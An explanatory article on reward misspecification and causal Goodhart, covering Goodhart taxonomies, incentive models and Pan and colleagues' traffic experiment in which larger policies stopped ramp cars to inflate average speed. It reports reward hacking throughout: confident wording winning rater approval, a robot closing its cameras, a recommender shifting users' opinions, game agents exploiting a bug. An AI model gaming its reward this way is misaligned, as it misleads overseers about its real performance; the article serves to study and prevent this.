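# Rewarding correlates instead of constituents of a goal: does it lead to causal Goodhart?

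## What does it mean to reward a correlate, and what is causal Goodhart?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a program turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Optimisation means pushing such a number upwards, whether by adjusting the system or by picking its best-scoring outputs. Choosing what the number should measure is hard because the outcome the designer wants, the goal G, is often difficult to measure. Designers therefore often reward a different quantity that is easier to measure, the proxy M.

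Suppose a city wants high throughput, meaning as many vehicles as possible passing a given point each hour. Its sensors measure speed, so it rewards an automated traffic controller for high average speed. Or suppose a company wants a chatbot to give correct answers. Checking answers is expensive, so the company asks people which of two replies they prefer, trains a reward model to predict those preferences, and uses its predictions as the reward. If the raters lean towards replies that sound confident, the company ends up rewarding confident wording. Both choices make some sense, because traffic on a well-run road tends to move quickly and people who know an answer tend to state it confidently. But what happens to throughput or correctness when a capable system works hard to raise speed or confidence?

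In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list an authoritative tone among the features that win human approval during training and that optimisation then targets. They call a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, and use "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the objective. They think the most common form is amplifying surface traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success. They cite two references for this but don't count cases, so it is best read as an informed impression.

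### Constituents and correlates

A constituent of a goal is part of what the goal consists in, so changing it changes the goal by definition. A correlate is a feature that tends to vary with the goal in observed data but is not part of it. For example, the dates in a history answer are constituents of its correctness. Replacing a wrong date with the right one makes the answer more correct, and no experiment is needed to show this. The answer's tone is a correlate, and changing "I think it was 1848" to "it was certainly 1848" does not affect its correctness.

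Speed is harder to classify because its effect on throughput depends on density. The University of Idaho's teaching page *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship* gives the standard identity that flow, in vehicles per hour, equals density, in vehicles per mile or kilometre, times speed. If density stayed fixed, faster traffic would mean more throughput, and speed would count as a constituent. But density varies, especially when a controller can hold cars back. Twenty vehicles per kilometre at 60 km/h give a flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour, while five per kilometre at 100 km/h give only 500. Traffic engineers define free-flow speed, the average speed of a motorist who meets no congestion, as the speed at which density and flow are zero, according to the University of Idaho's material on freeways, so an empty road would score highest on speed. When density can vary, speed is therefore a correlate, because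 throughput can rise or fall as speed increases.

Social scientists have argued over much the same distinction for decades. They measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or social standing, through indicators: survey answers, incomes, hospital visits. An indicator is reflective when the hidden quantity, the construct, causes it. Indicators are formative when they make the construct up. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, credit the sociologist H. M. Blalock with the first description of the difference, in 1964, and write the two kinds as equations that run in opposite directions:

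Reflective: y = α + λη + ε

Formative: η = α + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here η is the construct, y and the x's are indicators, α is a constant, λ and the γ's are the strengths of the effects, and ε and ζ stand for everything the equation leaves out. Education, income and occupational prestige are x's when the construct is socioeconomic status, since a rise in income raises a person's standing. Satisfaction with one's health is a y when the construct is how healthy people feel, because feeling healthier leads people to report being more satisfied.

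If a questionnaire loses one of its reflective items, it still measures the same construct, only less accurately, but if it loses a formative item, it measures something else. In Bollen and Bauldry's example, social interaction is measured as time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers, and dropping any of the four changes what is measured. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, makes the same point about constitutive components and warns against inferring an indicator's role from the data. Indicators can correlate because of shared wording or a common environment, and the parts of a coherent composite can fail to correlate at all.

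Bollen and Bauldry divide formative variables into three kinds, none of which is quite a constituent. Composite indicators add up exactly to a score, with weights and no error term, but they may be combined only for convenience. Causal indicators are part of the concept by definition and also cause it, but other things cause it too, which is why the ζ is needed. Covariates cause the construct without being part of its meaning. Age, sex and race, for example, may affect how healthy people feel, but they are not measures of perceived health. Constituents determine the concept exactly, as composite indicators determine a score, and are part of it by definition, as causal indicators are. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, come closest to this idea. In their diagrams, the indicators of a formative construct mathematically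 determine its value, so health-related quality of life is a summary of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and does not exist apart from them.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* a minority report, because the predominant view is that indicators depend on constructs and never the reverse. Someone designing a reward doesn't need to settle that dispute. They can use the thought experiment that Bollen and Bauldry recommend for telling the kinds of indicator apart, which asks whether all the indicators would change if the construct did, and whether the construct would change if one indicator did. For example, rewriting a wrong answer in a confident voice doesn't make it correct, so changing the indicator, confidence, leaves the construct, correctness, unchanged.

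Franklin and colleagues describe a medical case in which a reflective indicator changes while the condition it reflects does not. The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire with nine items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, where lower is better. If a course of cognitive behavioural therapy curbs a patient's overeating but does nothing for their depression, the appetite item improves and the total can drop by as much as three points. Franklin and colleagues raise this as a threat to the analysis of clinical data, but they doubt that many PHQ-9 items could change in this way, because symptoms such as hopelessness or thoughts of self-harm are so specific to depression. That reassurance holds for a therapist who is trying to treat the patient, but it would not hold for a system that was rewarded for the questionnaire total and could coach patients on how to fill in the form.

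### Where a correlate can sit

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. Apart from coincidence and quirks in data collection, three causal arrangements can make a proxy correlate with a goal it isn't part of.

The proxy may be an effect of the goal (G → M), as toll receipts on a motorway are an effect of throughput. The proxy and the goal may also share a cause (G ← X → M). For example, knowing a subject makes a writer both more often right and more likely to use confident wording. Speed and throughput are partly related in this way, because a stalled lorry lowers both. Or the proxy may be a cause of the goal (M → G). For example, checking sources before answering helps make the answer correct, but correctness does not consist in checking sources.

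These arrangements look alike in past observations but have different results when someone tries to increase the correlate. More source-checking should bring more correct answers. Raising toll receipts by doubling the toll will not bring more cars through, and using a firmer tone will not make the writer of an answer more knowledgeable.

### Three ways to get a reward wrong

Rewarding a correlate is only one way to misspecify a reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated environments and sorted such errors into three types, illustrating each with traffic. Misweighting means the proxy and the goal weight the same considerations differently, as when a reward counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration, and with it carbon emissions, too lightly. An ontological error means the proxy uses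 a different feature to capture the same concept, as when average speed replaces commute time as the measure of congestion. A scope error means the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Researchers still use this division, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). The ontological type could more plainly be called the wrong-feature error, and it includes rewarding speed or confident wording. It also includes leaving out a constituent of the goal, which is a different mistake from rewarding something that was never a constituent. For example, Pan and colleagues classify a reward for pandemic policy that ignores political cost as ontological.

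### The four types of Goodhart effect

The usual vocabulary for how this failure unfolds comes from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave formulas for them. It describes a regulator who cares about G but can act only on M, and whose only action at first is to accept states of the world in which M reaches some threshold c.

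Regressional Goodhart needs only noise:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

A case with a high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has noise that raises its M, so its G tends to be lower than its M suggests. This happens with any inexact metric. Garrabrant regarded it as by far the most benign of the four types, because the case with the highest M is still the best choice.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the observed relation no longer holds. One version is a change of regime at some value a:

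G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the relationship between the reading and the damage changes above that speed. In the other version, the relationship stays the same over the whole range, but the designer fitted too simple a curve to ordinary values, and the omitted terms become large at extreme values.

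Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator changes a state instead of choosing among states, and the change raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, so the goal does not improve. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill and starts practising basketball.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as M_R = G_R + X, where X is the slack between metric and goal, and let the agent choose the metric M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is what the agent wants. The agent acts first and favours states in which X and G_A are both high. When the regulator later selects for high M_R, it also selects for high X, and so gives the agent what it wants. If the regulator rewards the agent according to the metric, the result can be the cobra effect,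 named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

The fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, fits badly with the rest. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that the regressional and extremal types have statistical definitions, while the adversarial type depends on who is acting and why. This makes it very hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover every case. Manheim and Garrabrant concede much of this, since on their account an adversary does its damage through the other mechanisms. A single failure can therefore be both adversarial and causal, and there may be no answer to which of the two it "really" is.

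Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart itself into three cases, according to where in the diagram the regulator intervenes.

Metric manipulation is the most direct form of causal Goodhart. The regulator sets the metric M and changes nothing else, like a teacher who changes the grades in the register. What the students have learned stays the same, but their grades no longer track it.

In an intermediary intervention, the regulator sets a variable through which the goal affects the metric (G → X → M). For example, if a teacher hands out the answers before an exam, the register still records the results accurately, but the exam scripts no longer reflect what the students know. Once the regulator sets X, G and M are independent.

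A shared cause intervention changes X, which drives both G and M (G ← X → M). Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two correlated tests and a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Scores on both may well go up, but the training has changed one of the causes of the correlation. The remaining correlation depends on other factors, so further selection by the first test is less informative about the second.

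The shared cause case is a little different from the other two because the goal can rise with the proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse. For the chatbot, it would mean giving the model more knowledge, which the company wanted anyway, but tone would then be a less reliable guide. People who worry about a system that acts on the correlate without improving the goal are thinking of the other two cases, metric manipulation or an intermediary intervention.

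All three can happen without anyone being wrong about the facts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but the windmills then slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

### One population, three failures

The differences are easier to see in numbers. Let G follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) across a large population of cases, and let M be G plus independent noise that is also standard normal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for the goal one should expect at a given proxy value. With both means at zero it reads

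E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Both variances are 1, so the fraction is one half, and cases selected for M = 2 have an average G of 1. This shortfall of 1 is regressional Goodhart. It disappoints only someone who expected G to equal M, because the selected cases are still one standard deviation better than average, and cases with M = 4 would have an average G of 2.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects, based on that steady slope, that regressional Goodhart does not belong under Goodhart's law at all. The proxy was imperfect before anyone used it and is no less accurate at the top of the range, so no regularity has collapsed. This seems to be a correct reading of the law. The category is still useful as a baseline, because a noisy proxy always produces some shortfall of this kind, and a larger shortfall needs another explanation.

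Suppose we pick a case at random and set its M to 2, say by editing the record. This is written do(M = 2), which means M is set to 2 regardless of its usual causes. The edit does not affect G, so the expected G stays at 0, as it would after do(M = 4) or do(M = 400). This is the metric manipulation form of causal Goodhart, and it produces none of the gain that selection did.

In an extremal version, M has the same spread as before, but the relation reverses above M = 3, so each further point of M lowers expected G by half a point. Expected G is 1.5 at M = 3, 1 at M = 4, zero at M = 6 and −1 at M = 8. Only about 1.7 per cent of cases lie above 3, so a designer with a few dozen observations could easily miss the reversal. If we draw ten cases and keep the one with the highest M, its G averages about 1.0. The average rises to about 1.2 with a hundred draws, then falls to about 0.7 with a thousand.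 It falls without anyone intervening on any variable, because the larger search reaches further into the region where the relation is reversed.

In the basic example, M is an effect of G. Two other worlds can have the same joint distribution of G and M. In one, a standard normal X causes both, with G = 0.8X plus noise of variance 0.36 and M = 1.25X plus noise of variance 0.4375. In the other, M causes G, where M has variance 2 and G = M/2 plus noise of variance 0.5. Someone with only records of G and M would find the same correlation, about 0.71, in all three worlds.

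| How M relates to G | Average G in cases found with M = 2 | Average G after setting M to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M is an effect of G | 1 | 0 |
| M and G share a cause | 1 | 0 |
| M is a cause of G | 1 | 1 |

### Selecting against intervening

Selection yields 1 whichever way the causal arrows point, and only the result of the intervention depends on them. Garrabrant based a test on this in 2017. Causal Goodhart disappears when one samples cases that already have a high proxy value instead of acting to produce them, but the other three types remain. He gave the example of choosing among algorithms by their performance on test inputs. The choice does not change how an algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart cannot explain any failure that results. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction. A regulator who has the causal diagram wrong but only selects will suffer regressional or extremal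 effects, possibly severe, but no causal ones.

The test is less conclusive in the world with a shared cause, where G and M correlate only because X varies from case to case. Among cases with the same X, M carries no information about G. With X fixed at 0, for example, the cases with M = 2 have an average G of 0, just as they would if somebody had set M by hand. Manheim and Garrabrant note this and say that it resembles extremal Goodhart because the regime has changed. The restriction is realistic for the chatbot. If confident wording tracks correctness only because some writers know more than others, then picking the most confident of several replies by one writer to one question may not make a correct answer more likely, even though nobody has tampered with the tone. A failure under pure selection therefore shows that the proxy can fail without intervention, but it does not prove that the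 causal structure was harmless.

In 2017, Garrabrant had a definition of causal Goodhart and a test for it, but he could not think of a good AI example. He wrote that most AI was not acting in the kind of environment where the problem would arise, and that where it was, the error was easy to avoid. Dario Amodei and colleagues had already described a hypothetical example in 2016, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its own cameras. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* retells this case. A clean floor causes the robot to see no mess, but closing the cameras has the same effect without cleaning the floor. This is metric manipulation, though someone who thinks the robot has goals of its own could equally classify it as adversarial Goodhart.

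Gao and colleagues later proposed another hypothetical example, this one from language models. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a reward model trained on them may come to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart, but they describe the optimiser as selecting on length and expect the result to look much like regressional Goodhart. Under Garrabrant's test, it matters whether the optimiser selects long answers or makes answers longer. Picking the longest answers from a varied set, where length still correlates with informativeness, yields more informative answers on average. The correlation breaks when something lengthens an answer without adding information.

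## When does an optimiser push on the correlate instead of the goal?

An optimiser will push on a correlate when its actions can raise the proxy without advancing the goal, and when this is easier than raising the proxy through the goal. For example, a chatbot can sound more certain by changing a few words, but to be right about an obscure date it needs knowledge that it may not have. If firm wording and correct dates both raise its score, changing the wording is the easier way to raise it. The strongest argument that wrong-feature errors fail causally generalises from cases like this one.

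Designers can easily bring about this bypass condition without meaning to. They choose a correlate because it is easy to observe, and features that are easy to observe are often easy to change. (Correlates that cause the goal, such as source-checking, are an exception.)

An optimiser can raise the score on a constituent without achieving that part of the goal only by tampering with the measurement, for example by getting a wrong date in an answer recorded as right. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, describes one case without tampering and one with it. A firm that fits car windscreens switched from salaries to piece rates, and output rose, partly because fitters worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted better ones. Fitted windscreens are most of what such a firm wants from a fitter. The food company Heinz paid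 its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year. Earnings are close to a constituent of what a company wants, but the managers produced steady growth on paper by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the firm.

### Mapping the routes

To find out whether a bypass exists, one can draw the agent's situation as a causal diagram and trace the arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which have one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its utility (here, the reward) and a third for everything else. They ask whether an agent would use its decision D to control some variable X. Imagine that the decision could influence X but left everything else as it was. If the choice of decision would still matter to the agent's expected utility,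 the agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, every optimal policy satisfies

E[U given X_d] ≠ E[U]

for the situation the agent observes. Here X_d is the value that X would take under a decision d, and everything else stays as the optimal policy leaves it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path D → X → U.

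Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Because opinions lie on a path from decision to reward, the system may have an incentive to change them. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could earn the system more reward.

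The chatbot's reply affects the rater's approval along two paths, one through its content and then its correctness, and the other through its wording. The diagram therefore allows for a control incentive on both correctness and wording. If the raters cannot check the answers at all, there is no arrow from correctness to approval, and so no incentive to control correctness.

The goal can also suffer when it is not on any causal path to the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition of a control incentive ignores side effects, so every optimal policy might change a variable that the agent has no incentive to control. A traffic controller that holds cars back to keep the road fast would lower throughput as a side effect, even though it gains nothing from the lower throughput itself.

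A larger limitation here is that a diagram without numbers cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the chatbot could raise its score by being correct or by changing its wording, but to predict what it will do, we also need to know how hard each is.

### Two actions and their costs

Let the system put effort c into content and effort w into wording. Only content serves the goal, but the proxy responds to both, and three times as strongly to wording:

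G = c

M = c + 3w

cost = (c² + w²)/2

If the designer rewards M, the system maximises c + 3w − (c² + w²)/2. The subtracted term can stand for whatever holds the optimiser back, such as a worker's fatigue or a training penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. At the margin, a unit of content effort adds 1 to the proxy and c to the subtracted term, so the system stops at c = 1. A unit of wording effort adds 3 to the proxy and w to the subtracted term, so it stops at w = 3. The proxy reaches 1 + 9 = 10, and the goal reaches 1.

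If the designer had rewarded G directly, the system would have chosen c = 1 and w = 0, and the goal would also have been 1. So rewarding the proxy makes the proxy rise sharply but leaves the goal at the same value as rewarding G directly.

Improving content by one unit takes the same effort as improving wording by one unit, but wording raises the proxy M more. One extra point of M takes 1/2 a unit of effort through content alone and 1/18 through wording alone. The system still uses both, because each further unit of either takes more effort than the last. Nine of the ten points come from wording, and they are a clear case of causal Goodhart.

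The model is a special case of one by Gibbons about an employer and a worker, which follows 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Gibbons warns that this cost function rules out a potentially important case, in which the actions compete for the worker's attention, so effort on wording takes nothing away from content here. If the total effort were fixed, more effort on wording would leave less for content, and the goal would end up lower than under a direct reward.

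### Why correlation is a poor guide

A designer who looked at past records could easily miss the danger. Suppose that before anyone rewarded M, writers always put as much effort into wording as into content. Then w = c and M = 4G in every record, so the correlation is perfect. From these records, the designer would expect G to be 2.5 when M is 10, but once the system optimises M, G is only 1.

The economist George Baker explained what to look at instead in his work on incentive contracts, published in 2002. On his account a measure is useful when actions change it and the goal in the same direction. Gibbons, who drew on an earlier version, writes the effects of the two actions on the goal as a vector f and their effects on the measure as a vector g. In the example f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 3). If the employer pays b for each point of the measure, the worker chooses c = b and w = 3b, and the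 rate that gives the highest total surplus (the goal minus the cost of effort) is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the vectors. When they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and paying for the measure encourages the right mix of actions. At right angles, cos θ is 0 and paying for it achieves nothing. Here cos θ is about 0.32, an angle of roughly 72 degrees, and the best rate is only 0.1.

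| What the designer rewards | c | w | M | G | Cost | G minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, at rate 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The proxy, at rate 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| The proxy, at rate 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even at the best rate, rewarding the proxy produces only a tenth of the surplus that a direct reward would. The perfect correlation in the old records did not show this, because that correlation depended on how people behaved before the reward existed.

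A measure can also be good to reward even if it correlates weakly with the goal. Suppose a designer rewards content as scored by a crude spot check, which adds so much random error that the score's correlation with the goal is only 0.1. If the system cannot influence the error, it puts all its effort into content. Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, though his version of the model leaves out workers who dislike risk. In his example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may correlate highly because the business cycle moves both, yet paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect long-run actions that only the share price reflects. Noise still slows a learning system, which has to try more answers before it can tell what raises its score.

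If alignment only shows up once people respond to a reward, one way to test for it is to compare records from before and after the reward was introduced. Courty and Marschke (2008) proposed this test in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*. The sign of distortion is a fall in a measure's correlation with the goal after the measure is introduced. They used data from agencies that ran a US government job training programme. According to Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke found only weak support for distortion.

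Sloof and van Praag applied the test to Economic Value Added, a trademarked measure that many American companies began using for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s. It is roughly operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital employed. They compared it with shareholder returns. Companies chose whether to adopt the measure, and may have done so when it tracked their value unusually well, in which case the correlation would have fallen anyway. Sloof and van Praag therefore compared adopters with similar firms that had not adopted it, and they still found distortion and gaming. They add that Economic Value Added may be less distorted than most alternatives.

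However, the test can miss distortion. If every agent in the two-action model responded to the reward by adding 1 unit of content and 3 of wording, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the correlation would not change. The correlation falls only when some agents push on the proxy more than others, so a correlation that doesn't fall is weak evidence that a measure is sound.

### Gaming and improvement

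Computer scientists study the same problem under the name of strategic classification, where people change their behaviour in response to a rule that scores them. Much of the early work treated every such change as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what the change does to the quantity the rule is meant to predict. They treat each person's adaptation as an intervention in a causal model and define

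I(f) = average goal after people adapt to rule f − average goal before

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. The paper's example is a software company that screens applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. If skill leads to contributions and not the reverse, the extra contributions are gaming.

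By this definition the two-action system improves, because its goal goes from 0 to 1, even though wording accounts for nine-tenths of the rise in its proxy. The definition shows whether the reward did any good but not how far the proxy overstates that good, and a designer watching the proxy needs to know both.

Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who could reliably design rules that encourage improvement could use the same ability to discover causes. Suppose two variables are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The designer can set up a problem in which one variable is the goal and people can change only the other. If some rule improves the goal, the variable people can change must be a cause of it, and if no rule does, the goal must be a cause of that variable. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. Observational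 data alone generally cannot determine these directions, so the design procedure must also have used causal knowledge from another source.

The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause in some way, which is true in many models but not all. It rules out a general method that always chooses safe rewards from past correlations alone. A designer could still find one good reward by luck, and Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown causal discovery to be impossible, since experiments can provide information that observation lacks.

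### What the argument assumes

The bypass argument assumes that the system can affect the correlate without affecting the goal, and that it optimises hard enough to find this easier way to earn reward.

A chatbot can almost certainly influence a correlate in its replies, because it writes every word of them. A traffic controller is less certain to have such influence, since it can empty a road only if it has some way of keeping cars off it. Designers can sometimes prevent the optimiser from earning reward by influencing the correlate. In the recommender example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer earns reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, not what they click after earlier posts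 have changed those opinions.

It is easier to doubt that the routes are separate. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the goal Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z, which has no effect on the goal. People can change X and Z, at a cost that includes a term for changing both together. When that term is zero, people raise Z and leave X alone, which is pure gaming. When it is negative, raising Z costs less if X rises too, so people raise both and the goal improves. With one choice of costs that fits their formula, people raise Z by 1.25 and the goal rises by 0.75. With a positive term of the same size, Z still rises by 1.25 but the goal falls by 0.75. The rewarded correlate and the causal diagram are the same in all these cases, so whether the optimiser bypasses the goal depends entirely on the costs.

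A reward that combines several correlates can make honest work the best way to earn it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a student with a fixed number of hours and a grade based on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either form of cheating adds 1.5. As long as these returns stay constant, studying is at least as good as cheating whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

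This stops working if the tricks are efficient enough. If they earned 5 points an hour instead of 3, a student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights would then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds for any grading scheme in which higher marks never lower the grade. A single trick that raised both marks by 3 points an hour would have the same effect. So for a reward with several parts, honest work should be compared with the combination of tricks that achieves the same scores with the least effort.

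A better-hidden bypass takes more optimisation to find. In the two-action model, finding it takes almost none. A system that starts at c = 0 and w = 0 and takes a small step in the direction that raises M fastest will put three times as much into wording as into content. A trick that raises the measure only once it is complete, like the Heinz managers' shifted shipments, takes more searching or some understanding of how the measure works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) therefore also models agents who have incomplete information about the rule and the causal diagram. Keeping the rule secret is not a dependable defence, though. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can work out a hidden rule by watching its decisions, and a system in training can learn from the score it receives for each attempt.

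Weakening the incentive also weakens its useful effects. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) models managers whose performance the firm measures imperfectly. In that model, strong incentives make a manager respond more to what she privately knows, but they also draw resources towards whatever most easily raises the measured result. The two-action model has a similar trade-off. Cutting the reward rate from 1 to 0.1 reduces effort on wording from 3 to 0.3 and effort on content from 1 to 0.1, so the system still puts three times as much effort into wording.

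## What happened when average speed was rewarded in place of commute time?

The clearest example of a trained system optimizing a correlate of the intended goal comes from a simulated highway merge. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, and their larger models raised average speed by stopping cars on the on-ramp.

### The merge experiment

Their simulator, Flow, builds on SUMO, a popular program that models traffic car by car. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A trained policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, drives the others. In the merge network, cars from an on-ramp have to join the traffic on a straight highway. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and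 of the cars directly in front and behind, then sets the acceleration of the cars it controls. For a version of this task, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists ten accelerations for the policy to choose at each of 300 time steps.

The true reward, which measures the goal itself, is higher for short commutes and low acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with speed and keeps the other terms. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the weights in a later version as 1 for commute time or speed, 1 for acceleration and 0.1 for headway, the gap between cars. Only one term differs between the two rewards, so this is a fairly clean test of what happens when a reward uses the wrong feature.

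Pan and colleagues trained neural networks on the proxy, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. The smaller policies merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Above a certain size, the policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average commute time rose too, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition.

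Average speed and average commute time can rise together. Suppose ten cars each have 1 km to go. If they all travel at 72 km/h, each trip takes 50 seconds. If one car moves along the ramp at 1 km/h while the other nine speed up to 100 km/h, the average speed rises to about 90 km/h. But nine trips now take 36 seconds and the tenth takes an hour, so the average trip takes about six and a half minutes. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, but it can add any amount of time to the average commute.

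Speed is a slightly strange example of a wrong feature, because for a single car on a fixed route it determines the trip time exactly. The mismatch arises only when the designer averages speed over cars. The harmonic mean of the ten speeds, which gives slow cars much more weight, would have fallen from 72 to about 9 km/h in this example. One could fairly describe the mistake as weighting drivers wrongly, although Pan and colleagues classify it as an ontological, or wrong-feature, error.

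It is also unclear why only the larger networks stopped their cars. Braking and staying put is simple, so a small network could surely represent it. Size presumably affected which behaviour training produced, but the experiment does not show how.

The failure was hard to detect from behaviour alone. Pan and colleagues collected 23 policies for this task, and one of the researchers labelled 7 as problematic based on their true reward, after leaving out ambiguous cases. They then tested three detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a small trusted policy. The detectors ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

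Pan and colleagues also strengthened their systems in ways other than making them larger. They trained some for longer on an Atari game with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. In the traffic simulator they let a policy set accelerations more precisely, and the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant. Giving the policy better information in a pandemic simulator, through more infection testing, had a similar but smaller effect. Since the proxy gained little or nothing in the last two cases, not every loss in true reward resulted from a higher proxy score.

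### The other wrong-feature rewards

Four of the nine faulty rewards in the study are labeled ontological. As models grew, the true reward fell for three of these four, sharply for two of them.

| Environment | Goal | Change made in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
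| COVID | Balance of health, economy and political cost | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Points in the game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in three of the four wrong-feature cases and in two of the other five, where the proxy had the wrong weights or too narrow a scope. With only nine hand-picked cases, this difference is weak evidence about wrong-feature errors in general. The four wrong-feature cases are also less alike than their label suggests, because only the traffic and glucose proxies swap one feature for another.

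The COVID policy sets the level of social restrictions in a simulated city based on data from Austin, Texas. Its proxy includes public health and the economy, which are both constituents of the goal. Larger models tightened restrictions earlier, which improved both by keeping intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues still count the result as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection could provoke unrest, which the proxy omits.

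In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger models shot less but steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward did not suffer. Survival helped cause a high score, but some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. These agents earned a high proxy reward by staying alive without going anywhere. This is a cleaner case of causal Goodhart than the traffic example, and it comes from the one row in which the proxy generally worked.

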